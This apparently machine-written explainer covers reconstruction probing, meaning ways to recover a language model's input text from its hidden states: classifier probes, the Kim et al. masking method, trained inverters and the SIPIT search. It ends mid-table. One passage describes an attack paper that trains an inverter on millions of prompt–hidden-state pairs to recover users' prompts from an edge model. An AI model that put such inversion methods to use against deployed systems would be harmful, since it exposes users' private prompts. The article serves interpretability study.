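# Reconstruction probing: testing what can be recovered from a language model's internal representations

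## What does a probe test, and what changes when it must recover the input?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, computes with those lists layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. The lists in between are unlabeled, so nobody can tell what information they hold just by looking at them. A probe tests what information is there. For a classifier probe, the ordinary kind, a researcher picks a property of the text in advance, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and trains a small model to predict that property from the numbers. A reconstruction probe must instead recover the input text, or some part of it, from the same numbers.

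Recovering the input seems like a harder version of classifier probing, but it also settles many questions at once instead of one at a time. Even when the sentence is recovered, it remains unclear how much of it came from the representation and how much from a good guess.

### From text to hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In one of the textbook's examples, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for".

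The standard architecture for this is the transformer. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each token, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Jurafsky and Martin picture a stream at each token position: every layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Part of each layer works on one position at a time. The other part, attention, brings in material from other positions. Stripped of its complications, the output of attention at position *i* is a weighted sum,

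a_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j,

where x_j is the vector at position *j*, and the weight α_ij grows with the similarity between the vectors at *i* and *j*. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" can in this way take in a good deal from "chicken" and from "road". After a few layers, then, the vector at a position no longer stands for one word alone. Without this mixing, nobody could hope to recover a sentence from a single vector.

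An activation is any vector that a model computes while processing an input. A hidden state is the activation at one token position after one layer. BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that much of the probing literature examines, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. It therefore produces 60 hidden states for the five-token sentence "The lawyer questioned the judge", not counting those for the markers it adds at either end.

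The type of model determines which other positions a hidden state can draw on. In a left-to-right model, the most common type today, attention at each position covers only that position and the ones before it. The hidden state for "questioned" can hold information about "lawyer", but at most a prediction about "judge". Only the last token's hidden state has had access to the whole text. In a masked model such as BERT, attention runs in both directions, so every hidden state can draw on every word. Predicting the next word would be trivial for such a model because that word is already in its input, so it is trained differently. According to Jurafsky and Martin, BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask symbol and a few with random tokens, and has the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. Masked models are therefore already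 trained to do a limited kind of reconstruction.

What turns a hidden state back into words is the prediction head. It takes the hidden state **h** from the last layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logits **u**. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

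y_k = exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j).

BERT's output head turns 768 numbers into 30,000 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. A masked model's head gives probabilities for the token at the current position, while a left-to-right model's head gives probabilities for the next token.

### One classifier probe, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's hidden states hold parts of speech. The researcher starts with some thousands of sentences in which someone has tagged every word as a noun, verb, determiner and so on. BERT processes the sentences with its own weights frozen, and the researcher stores the hidden state of each word at one chosen layer, together with the tag. Then comes the probe, which in its simplest form is a single formula, given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) as

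logits = W**h** + **b**.

The matrix W has one row of 768 weights for each tag, so the score for "verb" is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the hidden state plus a constant from **b**. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the prediction head. Training adjusts W and **b** until the correct tag usually gets the highest probability. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences not used in training.

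*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when it is transplanted into a run that answers directly. Hidden states from the same chain closely resemble each other. To avoid testing the probe on near-copies of its training data, the experimenters divide the data by question into five groups and score each group with a probe trained on the other four.

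Researchers deliberately keep probes small because a probe with several layers may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the hidden state's values, so it can detect only information that the hidden state already encodes in a form those sums can extract.

Even a linear probe with a good score can mislead. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a part-of-speech probe that is right 85% of the time. Many words almost always belong to one category ("lawyer" is always a noun), so a probe that has learned only to identify words will get most tags right. The 85% may then reflect word identity rather than grammar. A probe also measures whether information is available in a hidden state, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses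 is different from whether the model relies on it. Finally, the researcher chooses the tags, so a part-of-speech probe won't show whether the same hidden state also holds other information, such as the tense of a verb three words back.

### The same vector, with the text as the answer

A reconstruction probe can use the same hidden state of "questioned" to recover the whole input sentence instead of a part-of-speech tag. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 2.4 × 10²² possible five-token sequences, compared with a dozen or so parts of speech. Nobody has to annotate the data, because the correct answer is the input text itself, so any text can be used.

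Reconstruction also removes the confusion between word and category, because the probe must now recover the word itself. But it introduces a new confusion, between what the vector encodes and what can be guessed from the regularity of language. Most of those 10²² sequences are gibberish, and anyone who has recovered "The lawyer questioned the" can propose "witness" or "judge" without further help from the vector. A fluent reconstruction therefore always depends partly on such guesses.

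Scoring is also less clear-cut, because a reconstruction can be partly right, whereas a tag is either right or wrong. "The attorney questioned the judge" has one wrong token but nearly the right meaning. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, count the prompts recovered perfectly, the share of correct tokens, and the character-level similarity between the original and recovered text. In one of their settings, 66.9% of ten-token prompts came back exactly, while the average similarity for the same output was 0.918 out of 1. Which measure matters depends on whether the researcher cares about exact wording or gist, so a figure for "recovery" means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

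### Three ways to reconstruct

The first way is to use the model's own prediction head, which already maps hidden states to words. A researcher can arrange the input so that the head must rely on one hidden state, then read off the probability the head gives to the original words. Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023) do this with masked models in *Reconstruction Probing*, without training a probe. The title is also their name for the technique, the Kim et al. method, which is only one kind of reconstruction probing. It measures what the hidden state contributes to the model's own predictions, so it misses any information the head cannot read.

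Another way to recover the input is to search for it. The researcher has the activation **h** and a copy of the model, *f*, and looks for an input *x* that makes the distance between *f*(*x*) and **h** as small as possible. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, but in a left-to-right model the researcher can find the tokens one at a time, because the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of a, b and c and the hidden prompt "a b". Running the model on "a", "b" and "c" shows that only "a" reproduces the vector observed at the first position. The researcher then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the results with the vector at the second position. With 30,000 tokens and five positions, this takes at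 most 150,000 trials instead of about 10²². The procedure needs the hidden states at every position, because the last one alone gives no way to check the early guesses.

A researcher can check a candidate found by search by feeding it back into the model and seeing whether its activation matches the given one. An exact match proves that the candidate is the original input if *f* is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. Otherwise, the search may have found another member of the preimage, the set of all inputs that produce the given activation. In practice, matches are only approximate, so the relevant set is often the ε-preimage, which also includes inputs whose activations lie within a small distance ε of the given one.

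The remaining way is to train an inverter, a decoder that writes out the input text when given an activation. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) has a typical set-up. The attackers run varied prompts through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with public weights, and record the hidden state each one produces, which gives 2.68 million pairs of prompts and hidden states. They then train T5-base, an existing text-generating model, to write the prompt token by token from the hidden state. They keep the prompt templates used in the attack out of the training data, so that the inverter cannot succeed by memorizing them. Once trained, an inverter needs only the activation, which can be a single vector.

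An inverter learns both how activations correspond to text and what text usually looks like. The second is the decoder prior, which is what the inverter would guess from its knowledge of language without an activation. Its output mixes the two, so we can't tell from the output which parts came from the activation and which came from the prior.

| Method | Needs labels? | Needs a hypothesis in advance? | What the researcher trains | What a good score means |
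|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier probe | Yes, one for each example | Yes, the property to predict | A small classifier | The activation allows someone to predict the property, perhaps by way of something that goes along with it |
| The model's own prediction head | No | Only a choice of which words to test | Nothing | The hidden state makes the right words more probable in the model's own predictions |
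| Search | No | No | Nothing, but the search needs the model's weights | The input found produces the same activation; if the model is injective and the match exact, it is the original |
| Inverter | No | No | A decoder, sometimes on millions of pairs | The activation and the decoder prior together are enough to write the text |

Search and inverters have the advantage of not requiring a hypothesis. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a good enough copy, and a recovered sentence doesn't show which of its properties the model uses.

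### Origins

Reconstruction became prominent through work on images. Around 2014, when networks had become good at classifying photographs, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) examined how much of a photograph survived inside such a network. Starting from random noise, the method changed the pixels step by step to bring the new image's activation closer to the original's, with an added penalty that favoured smooth, natural-looking images. The early layers gave back essentially the original photograph, and the later convolutional layers gave faithful but fuzzier pictures. The last layers gave arrangements of parts. For example, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, at various places and sizes.

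Even in those last reconstructions, the search found a good match to the final layer's activations, with an average error of 8.5% on a scale set by how far apart the activations of different photographs lie. The network produces nearly the same activations for a photograph of one flamingo and an image of a jumble of them, which means that the ε-preimage is large and the search returned one member of it. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty, the activations still matched very well, but the images hardly resembled photographs.

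Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained inverters for much the same network. Their reconstructions from the top layers were blurry, but they had the right colours and put objects in roughly the right place, both of which the search had lost. Search returns one image that fits the activation, while an inverter trained to minimise squared error returns an average over all the natural images that could have produced it, so whatever these images share comes out clearly and the rest blurs. The inverter is also faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per image against 6 seconds for search.

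The average can include details that come from the decoder prior rather than the representation. In the same paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted several older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from greyscale versions of the photographs. The inverter still produced green grass and blue sky, and was often right, because grass is usually green. These colours must have come from the decoder prior, since the descriptions contained no colour. It is harder to tell from the picture alone the source of the colours reconstructed from the classifier's top layers, because the classifier's input was in colour. Researchers still compare vision networks by reconstructing images from their representations; *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* finds that networks trained on image-based tasks keep more of the picture than those trained to match images with captions.

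For text, the first steps toward recovering the input were classifier probes that tested for properties increasingly close to the input itself. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether three things could be predicted from a single vector representing a whole sentence: how long the sentence was, whether a given word occurred in it, and which of two words came first. One kind of vector was the average of the word vectors. The other came from a recurrent network, an older design that takes in words one by one, which Adi and colleagues had trained to encode a sentence so that a decoder could reproduce it.

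An average is the same whatever order its terms come in, yet a classifier given the averaged vector and two words from the sentence could tell which word came first 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Adi and colleagues gave the classifier only the two words, without the sentence vector, accuracy fell by about 3 points. Nearly all of the apparent knowledge of word order had come from English, where some words tend to precede others. With the recurrent network's vectors, accuracy reached 91% at the largest vector size and fell much further when the vectors were removed, so those vectors did hold information about word order.

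A poor reconstruction may reflect the decoder's limits more than what the vector contains. When Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence before encoding it, classifiers could still read length, content and order from the recurrent network's vectors about as well as before. However, the decoder's reconstructions fell from 32.5 to 8.2 on BLEU, a measure of how much the output overlaps with the original. The words were still in the vectors, but a decoder trained on ordinary English could not reproduce them.

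Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, moved from sentence vectors to the hidden states of single words. Using five-word sentences like the one about the lawyer and the judge, they tested what one word's hidden state reveals about another word. For example, can a classifier tell from the hidden state of "questioned" whether the subject is singular or plural, male or female, animate or inanimate? They built the sentences so that classifiers given vectors that ignore context performed at chance on every word except the one being asked about, which rules out clues in the probed word itself. With hidden states from BERT and two other models of the time, classifiers often reached near-perfect accuracy, but not always. In BERT, they could identify the subject's gender from the other words' hidden states only about 75% of the time.

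Klafka and Ettinger then tested whether a classifier could identify which of 30 nouns was the subject, a task close to reconstruction. Accuracy was far above chance but well short of 100%, and they suggest that hidden states encode general features of the neighbouring words more reliably than the words themselves. They may be right, but accuracy on this task is not directly comparable with accuracy on yes-or-no questions about features. A perfect answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides one bit of information, while a classifier that picked the right noun out of 30 only half the time, with its errors spread evenly, would extract about one and a half bits. They also note that a stronger classifier might do better. More recently, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports high accuracy for linear probes that identify the subject, verb and object of simple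 sentences from a large language model's hidden state at the final full stop.

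## How much does one word's hidden state reveal about the words around it?

Klafka and Ettinger had to train a new classifier for each property of a neighbouring word they tested. Kim and colleagues instead used masked models' ability to fill in missing words. If the hidden states for "Buddy" in "Buddy chased the cat" hold information about "chased", then supplying them to BERT should improve its guess when "chased" is missing.

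BERT's predictions improved most for words that were close together or grammatically related. But Kim and colleagues found that almost none of the improvement came from information that the hidden states for "Buddy" had gained from the rest of the sentence.

### The procedure

In the Kim et al. method, the model first processes all of "Buddy chased the cat" as usual, and the researcher stores the vector at Buddy's position at every layer. Attention may have mixed information from "chased", "the" and "cat" into these vectors.

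The researcher next masks every word except "Buddy" and runs the model again. At each layer, the researcher replaces the model's new vector for "Buddy" with the one stored from the same layer of the first run. The model computes the vectors at the masked positions as usual. At each layer, those positions can attend to Buddy's stored vector, which is the only input computed from the original sentence.

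The researcher then records the probability that the prediction head gives to "chased" at the second position, "the" at the third and "cat" at the fourth. The head never takes the vector for "Buddy" as input, so information in that vector can reach it only by passing through attention into a masked position. The researcher repeats the run with "chased" as the only visible word, then "the", then "cat". A four-word sentence yields 12 results, one for each pair of a visible source word and a masked target word.

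A word like "the" is likely almost anywhere, so its probability has to be compared with a baseline. For their baseline, Kim and colleagues mask every word and leave out the position embeddings, the vectors added to the input to mark where each token stands. Every masked position then receives the same input, so the model must give the same probabilities at each one. They expect these probabilities to reflect the model's general bias toward some words, based for instance on how often each word occurred in training.

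The score compares the probability *p* from the run with Buddy's stored vectors to the baseline probability *q*. It is the log odds ratio:

LOR(p, q) = ln [ (p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q)) ].

Suppose "chased" gets a probability of 0.20 with Buddy's vectors and 0.01 in the baseline. The odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101, a ratio of about 24.75. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 3.2. A score of zero means the probability didn't change, and a negative score means it fell. Because the score measures only improvement, a word can score high and still be very unlikely. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.0002, for example, scores about 3.0.

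### Results for three models

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 sentences from MNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs from many genres. They left out sentences that crowdworkers had written for the dataset and transcribed speech, which is less like the models' training text. They tested the large version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters, and two related models. RoBERTa, with 355 million, is a later model with much the same design. DistilBERT, with 66 million, is a small model trained to imitate BERT.

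The right word was among the model's top ten guesses only 22.1% of the time in BERT, 7.9% in RoBERTa and 8.2% in DistilBERT, even though the source word's vectors came from a run in which every word was visible. Kim and colleagues conclude that the vectors hold something more abstract than the identities of the surrounding words, which agrees with Klafka and Ettinger's suggestion.

Even BERT's 22.1% could be roughly matched without looking at any hidden state, by always guessing the ten most common tokens of written English. Those tokens, which include the comma and the full stop, make up something like a quarter of running text.

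The log odds ratios show more of a pattern. To test whether grammar mattered, Kim and colleagues ran a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In "Buddy chased the cat", "chased" is the head of "Buddy" and "cat", and "cat" is the head of "the". That makes "chased" a more distant ancestor of "the", while neither "Buddy" nor "the" is an ancestor of the other. BERT also splits "Buddy" into "Bud" and "dy", so pieces of the same word form a separate group.

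In all three models, a word's vectors improved guesses of its head, its direct dependents and other pieces of the same word more than guesses of unrelated words. The gain was largest for pieces of the same word, except in DistilBERT, where it was larger when the source of the vectors was the head of the target, the word being guessed. More distant ancestors and descendants gained more than unrelated words in BERT, but not in the other two models. Whether the source was above or below the target in the tree made no consistent difference.

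The gain also fell as words got farther apart, most sharply from adjacent words to words two positions apart, and then more slowly. When distance was measured in links along the tree, the gain fell steadily in BERT. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT it rose slightly from seven links on, but results for such distant pairs varied so much that Kim and colleagues are unsure whether the rise is real.

Kim and colleagues also hypothesized that the vectors of function words, such as "the", "is" and "that", might have more room for information about the rest of the sentence. These words mainly serve grammar and carry less information of their own than nouns or verbs, but their vectors are just as long. BERT's results fit this hypothesis for every type of function word tested. RoBERTa showed no consistent difference, and DistilBERT mostly showed the opposite. All three models showed a large gain between auxiliaries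 and their verbs, as in "is sleeping", perhaps because the two must agree in form. The gain was always smallest between a word like "that" and the verb of the clause it introduces. Kim and colleagues speculate that "that" may hold information about the whole clause instead of just the verb.

A different method gave clearer support for the idea. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's hidden states in left-to-right models. Across models of the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the decoder did best with determiners, such as "the", and punctuation, and worst with nouns. However, their score doesn't subtract what the decoder could guess without the hidden states, so part of the difference could arise if the text before a determiner is easier to guess than the text before a noun.

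### Where the gain comes from

The baseline and the run with Buddy's stored vectors differ in three ways. The second run has position embeddings, it reveals the word "Buddy", and it uses vectors from the full sentence. Kim and colleagues separate the three by adding them one at a time:

1. The input consists only of masks, without positions. This is the baseline.
2. The input still consists only of masks, but with positions.
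3. "Buddy" is visible, and the model computes Buddy's vectors itself from the masked sentence.
4. The researcher overwrites those vectors with the ones stored from the full sentence.

Log odds ratios add up along such a sequence, so each one shows how much of the total its step accounts for. If positions raise the probability of "chased" from 0.01 to 0.05, and revealing "Buddy" raises it from 0.05 to 0.20, the log odds ratios are 1.65 and 1.56. They sum to 3.21, the log odds ratio for the full rise from 0.01 to 0.20.

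Kim and colleagues give these results as charts, broken down by grammatical relation. The table shows roughly how far the effects reach on them.

| What is added | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, with every word masked | up to about 10 | up to about 3 | down to about −0.75 |
| The source word itself | up to about 2.5 | up to about 5 | up to about 1.5 |
| What its vectors took in from the full sentence | up to about 0.1 | down to about −2 | down to about −0.6 |

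Only the last row bears on the original question, and its values are close to zero or negative. In BERT, the stored vectors helped slightly when the source and target were pieces of the same word, or when the source was the target's head or ancestor. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT, they generally made the guess worse or had no effect. The models guessed "chased" about as well, or better, when given only the word "Buddy" and its position as when given vectors computed from a sentence containing "chased".

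Most of BERT's gain appears before any word is visible, which also explains why the gain falls so little with distance. It averages about 10 for adjacent words and about 7 for words 20 or more positions apart. "Buddy" can hardly reveal that much about a word 20 positions away, so most of those 7 points must come from the positions, which the baseline lacks and every other run has.

BERT's baseline looks doubtful. If it reflected word frequency, it would give "the" a probability of about 0.05, and a gain of 7 would raise that above 0.98. But BERT gets the right word into its top ten only 22.1% of the time, so it can't typically give the right word such a high probability. Its baseline probabilities must usually be far below the words' real frequencies. Removing the positions seems to have disrupted BERT's predictions rather than shown which words it expects in general. If so, much of the measured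 gain is recovery from that disruption.

The grammatical pattern has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the gain from positions alone was also larger for grammatically related pairs. In that comparison the source word is masked like all the others, so its relation to the target cannot have influenced the model, and the related pairs must differ from the unrelated ones in some other way.

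Sentence length may explain some of the apparent effect of grammar and distance, if the models guess differently in long masked sentences. A 10-word sentence has 90 ordered pairs of words, of which 18, or 20%, link a word with its grammatical head. In a 40-word sentence, the share is 78 out of 1,560, or 5%. Unrelated pairs and distant pairs therefore both come disproportionately from long sentences.

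The gain from revealing the source word is easier to interpret. Some words predict others. "United", for example, makes "States" likely whether or not the model has seen the rest of the sentence. Kim and colleagues note that earlier work found that grammatically related words tend to predict one another in ordinary text. A model that has learned which words go together can therefore show a grammatical pattern without storing anything about this sentence in Buddy's vectors. The same difficulty arose with Adi and colleagues' averaged sentence vectors.

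This also weakens the test of the function-word hypothesis. The BERT scores that supported it come mostly from positions and word associations, so they are weak evidence of how much context "the" or "is" can hold.

Kim and colleagues looked at individual pairs to see when the full-sentence vectors made a difference. Of the 100 pairs that benefited most, 52 in BERT and 80 in DistilBERT involved predicting an apostrophe from a fragment such as "m", "t" or "re". The letter "m" is ambiguous on its own, but its vector in "I'm" evidently encodes that it belongs to a contraction, which lets the model restore the apostrophe. The full-sentence vectors hurt predictions most for fixed combinations such as "according to" and "United States", where the source word was already enough and, in Kim and colleagues' view, the added context only weakened the signal. They found no recognisable pattern in RoBERTa.

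### Causal, and without a trained probe

Kim and colleagues call their method causal because it changes the information available to the model and measures the effect on its predictions. Researchers now generally call this kind of transplant "activation patching". The causal claim is sound for the comparison between steps 3 and 4, because both runs have the same visible word, masks and positions, so any difference in the prediction comes from the transplanted vectors.

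The results about grammar and distance rest on the comparison between steps 1 and 4, which does not isolate the cause in this way. Kim and colleagues attribute the whole difference between those steps to how context changes a single token's representation, but their own decomposition shows that most of the difference has other causes. An effect in a masked sentence also does not show that BERT uses the hidden state of "Buddy" to process "chased" in the ordinary sentence, where "chased" itself is in the input.

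Kim et al. also point out that their method needs no trained probe, which removes the worry that the probe itself works out the answer. But training also lets a classifier learn where in a vector to find the information. In their method, the model's own attention layers have to find it without further training.

When BERT fills in a mask during training, the masked word is hidden from every position in the sentence, so no neighbour's vector can contain more than a guess about it. BERT can learn to use "Buddy" as a clue to the missing word, but it has no reason to learn to extract a record of that word from Buddy's vector. In the Kim et al. method such a record may exist, because Buddy's vectors come from a run in which "chased" was visible. If BERT's layers can't extract that record, the score stays near zero however much information about "chased" the vector holds.

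There is good reason to think this happened. Klafka and Ettinger's classifiers, which were trained to find the relevant information in BERT's hidden states, often succeeded, and search methods have since recovered whole inputs exactly from the hidden states of newer models. The near-zero scores therefore show only that BERT's prediction machinery extracts little information from the transplanted vectors, which may contain much more.

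Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that context harms the models' representations, since other research has found that the later layers make meaningful changes. They suggest that the transplant may fall outside the conditions in which the models were trained and so add noise.

The second run masks an unusually large share of the words. According to *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022), BERT's designers chose a rate of 15% because they thought a model could not learn good representations with too much of the text hidden. The Kim et al. method masks three of the four words in "Buddy chased the cat", and 95% of a 20-word sentence.

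BERT can apparently cope with heavy masking to some extent. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) used BERT to score different arrangements of 1,000 texts, at masking levels up to 100%. Every text had arrangements that scored differently, so the predictions still carried some information. The paper describes BERT's predictions under heavy masking as usable but doesn't claim they are accurate. In any case, heavy masking affects steps 3 and 4 equally, so it can't by itself explain why the stored vectors did worse than the plain word.

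The other oddity is that reconstruction probing combines a vector from a full sentence with empty surroundings. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simple geometric case. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius *r*, and two of them are at (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though both coordinates come from natural activations. The same can happen with positions in a sentence. BERT produced both Buddy's stored vector and the vector for a mask, but it never produces the two side by side.

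Grant and colleagues found that several common kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, or misleading if it triggers computations that don't normally occur. They did not examine the Kim et al. method, so it is unknown which applies here. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that estimates from patching become more entangled with other effects as the replaced activation and its replacement grow further apart. Masking everything but one word probably makes that distance large.

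As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose masking only the target word. With "Buddy", "the" and "cat" all visible, the input would look much more like BERT's training data. The visible words would supply most of the clues, so the test would measure only what Buddy's vectors add to them. This would make the test narrower but better controlled. It would still depend on BERT finding information in a place it was never trained to use.

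### Later work

Hardly anyone has taken up the method. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (Scivetti and Schneider, 2025) mentions it in passing as an example of more controlled probing, but uses ordinary classifiers to study phrases like "day to day". No published study seems to have carried out the proposed remedy or repeated the experiments on newer masked models. Kim and colleagues tried to include newer models but ran into technical problems, such as a software library that did not support masked prediction for one of them.

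Research on masked diffusion language models has used similar transplants, apparently without influence from Kim and colleagues. These models generate text by filling in masks, and they are trained at every masking rate from almost zero to almost 100%, so heavily masked sentences are normal input for them. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a small trial that moved hidden states from lightly masked runs into heavily masked ones. These transplants affected reconstruction differently from random transplants, but according to the paper, the trial was too small to estimate the size of the effect.

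The closest and most substantial successor comes from Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. They used statements of fact, of the type "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". In one run they masked only the answer, "Paris". In another they also masked the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", which made the answer much harder to predict. They then restored hidden states from the first run in the second and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

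(p_restored − p_both masked) / (p_answer masked − p_both masked).

A value of 1 means full recovery. In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, restoring the first nine layers gave a value of 0.936, and almost all of the effect was at the subject's position.

The restored vectors come from a run in which the answer was already hidden, so they can contain clues to "Paris" but no record of the word. This matches the model's training conditions and avoids the main weakness of the Kim et al. method. It also means the method tests whether a hidden state helps the model work out a missing word, rather than whether it records a neighbouring one.

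Much of the recovery, but not all of it, comes from restoring the subject's identity. Restoring only what attention contributed in the first layer brought back 0.238. When Guo and colleagues allowed the subject's tokens to attend only to the words that express the relation ("is in"), 84% of that effect remained. So in this case a word's hidden state does take in something from its neighbours that helps the model fill a gap. Guo and colleagues found the same mechanism in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B, but they tested only short factual statements, not the ordinary prose that Kim and colleagues used.

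## Can the exact input be found by search from hidden states?

The Kim et al. method relied on BERT's own layers to extract information from a transplanted vector. A search compares hidden states directly, so it can use any difference between them, whether or not the model's later layers would use it.

For left-to-right models, a search can recover the input exactly. In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last position. They also published SIPIT, the token-by-token search introduced earlier, which recovered every prompt they tested. However, SIPIT needs the hidden states at all positions. If only the last one is available, the proof guarantees that a unique answer exists but gives no practical way to find it.

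### Why different prompts give different hidden states

Two different token sequences are unlikely to produce the same hidden state, even though some steps in a transformer can give the same output for different vectors. Its normalization step, for example, gives the same output for a vector and for that vector with a constant added to every number. Attention takes weighted averages, and many sets of numbers have the same average. But a language model receives only sequences of tokens, not arbitrary vectors, and there are finitely many sequences up to a given length. For two of them to share a hidden state, their vectors would have to happen to coincide in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

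A toy model shows why this is so unlikely. It has two tokens, a and b, and represents them by the numbers α and β. The hidden state at the second position is the second token's number plus *w* times the first token's number. The prompt "a b" therefore gives β + *w*α, and "b a" gives α + *w*β. The difference is

(β + *w*α) − (α + *w*β) = (β − α)(1 − *w*).

The prompts collide only if α = β or *w* = 1. Each condition defines a plane in the three-dimensional space of α, β and *w*, and a plane has no volume. Values drawn from a normal distribution therefore have zero probability of landing on either plane.

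For a real transformer, the difference between two hidden states is too complicated to factor like this. Nikolaou and colleagues instead use the fact that the hidden state is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is any function made by adding, multiplying or chaining real-analytic functions, or by dividing by one that is never zero. The usual parts of a transformer are all built this way.

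If a real-analytic function is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere. Otherwise, its zeros form a set with no volume, like the two planes. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, isn't real-analytic because it is zero on half the number line but not on the other half. The proof therefore does not cover models that use ReLU. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use real-analytic activation functions.

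For two prompts *s* and *s*′, the proof looks at the squared distance between their last hidden states **r**, as a function of all the parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖**r**(*s*; θ) − **r**(*s*′; θ)‖².

The difference between the two prompts' last hidden states is either zero for every θ or nonzero for almost every θ. A single setting of the parameters that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. They switch off the layers if the prompts differ in their last token or in length. The last hidden state is then just the last token's embedding plus its position embedding, and they choose embeddings that make this sum different for the two prompts. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch, which makes the last hidden state depend on the token there.

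The proof needs this step. Suppose the toy model handles three tokens by adding *w* times the sum of the first two numbers to the last one. Then "a b b" and "b a b" end in the same state for all values of α, β and *w*. A transformer avoids this because it has information about positions and can attend to a specific one.

For any two prompts, the parameter settings that give both the same last hidden state have zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so these settings still have zero volume when combined across all pairs. A randomly initialized model therefore gives every prompt a different last hidden state with probability one.

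### What training does, and what the theorem assumes

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision between prompts remains zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. This map may stretch and bend the space of parameters but, outside a set with no volume, doesn't flatten it. The possible weights therefore stay spread over a volume instead of concentrating in the set where prompts collide.

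In the toy model, suppose the loss is (*w* − 1)²/2, which is smallest at *w* = 1, where "a b" and "b a" collide. A training step of size η multiplies the distance between *w* and 1 by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, *w* gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. With η = 1, the first step moves every starting value exactly to 1. The theorem excludes this case by requiring step sizes strictly between 0 and 1. But even with η = 0.1, 100 steps shrink the distance to about 0.00003 of its starting value, so hidden states that the theorem guarantees are different can still be very close.

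Exceptions are easy to construct by hand. If two tokens have identical embeddings (α = β in the toy model), replacing one with the other doesn't change the hidden states. One could also give two positions the same embedding and tune the other weights to suppress any remaining signal about position. Random initialization and ordinary training have zero probability of producing either case.

The theorem covers full-batch and mini-batch gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with a more elaborate optimizer such as Adam. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to smooth optimizers of this kind, and to the last position's hidden state at every layer. Both proofs treat parameters as real numbers with unlimited precision. Von Strauss points out that computers store them on a finite grid, where the argument about sets without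 volume no longer strictly applies. The proof also doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, and whether injectivity still holds with them is an open theoretical question.

### SIPIT, step by step

To see SIPIT at work, take the toy model again with three letters, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, and with *w* = 0.5. The hidden state at each position is the token's own number plus half the sum of the numbers before it. For the prompt "c a b", the hidden states are 4, then 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, then 2 + 0.5 × (4 + 1) = 4.5. The searcher has these three values and a copy of the model, and computes what each letter would give:

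| Position | Letters found so far | State if a | State if b | State if c | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
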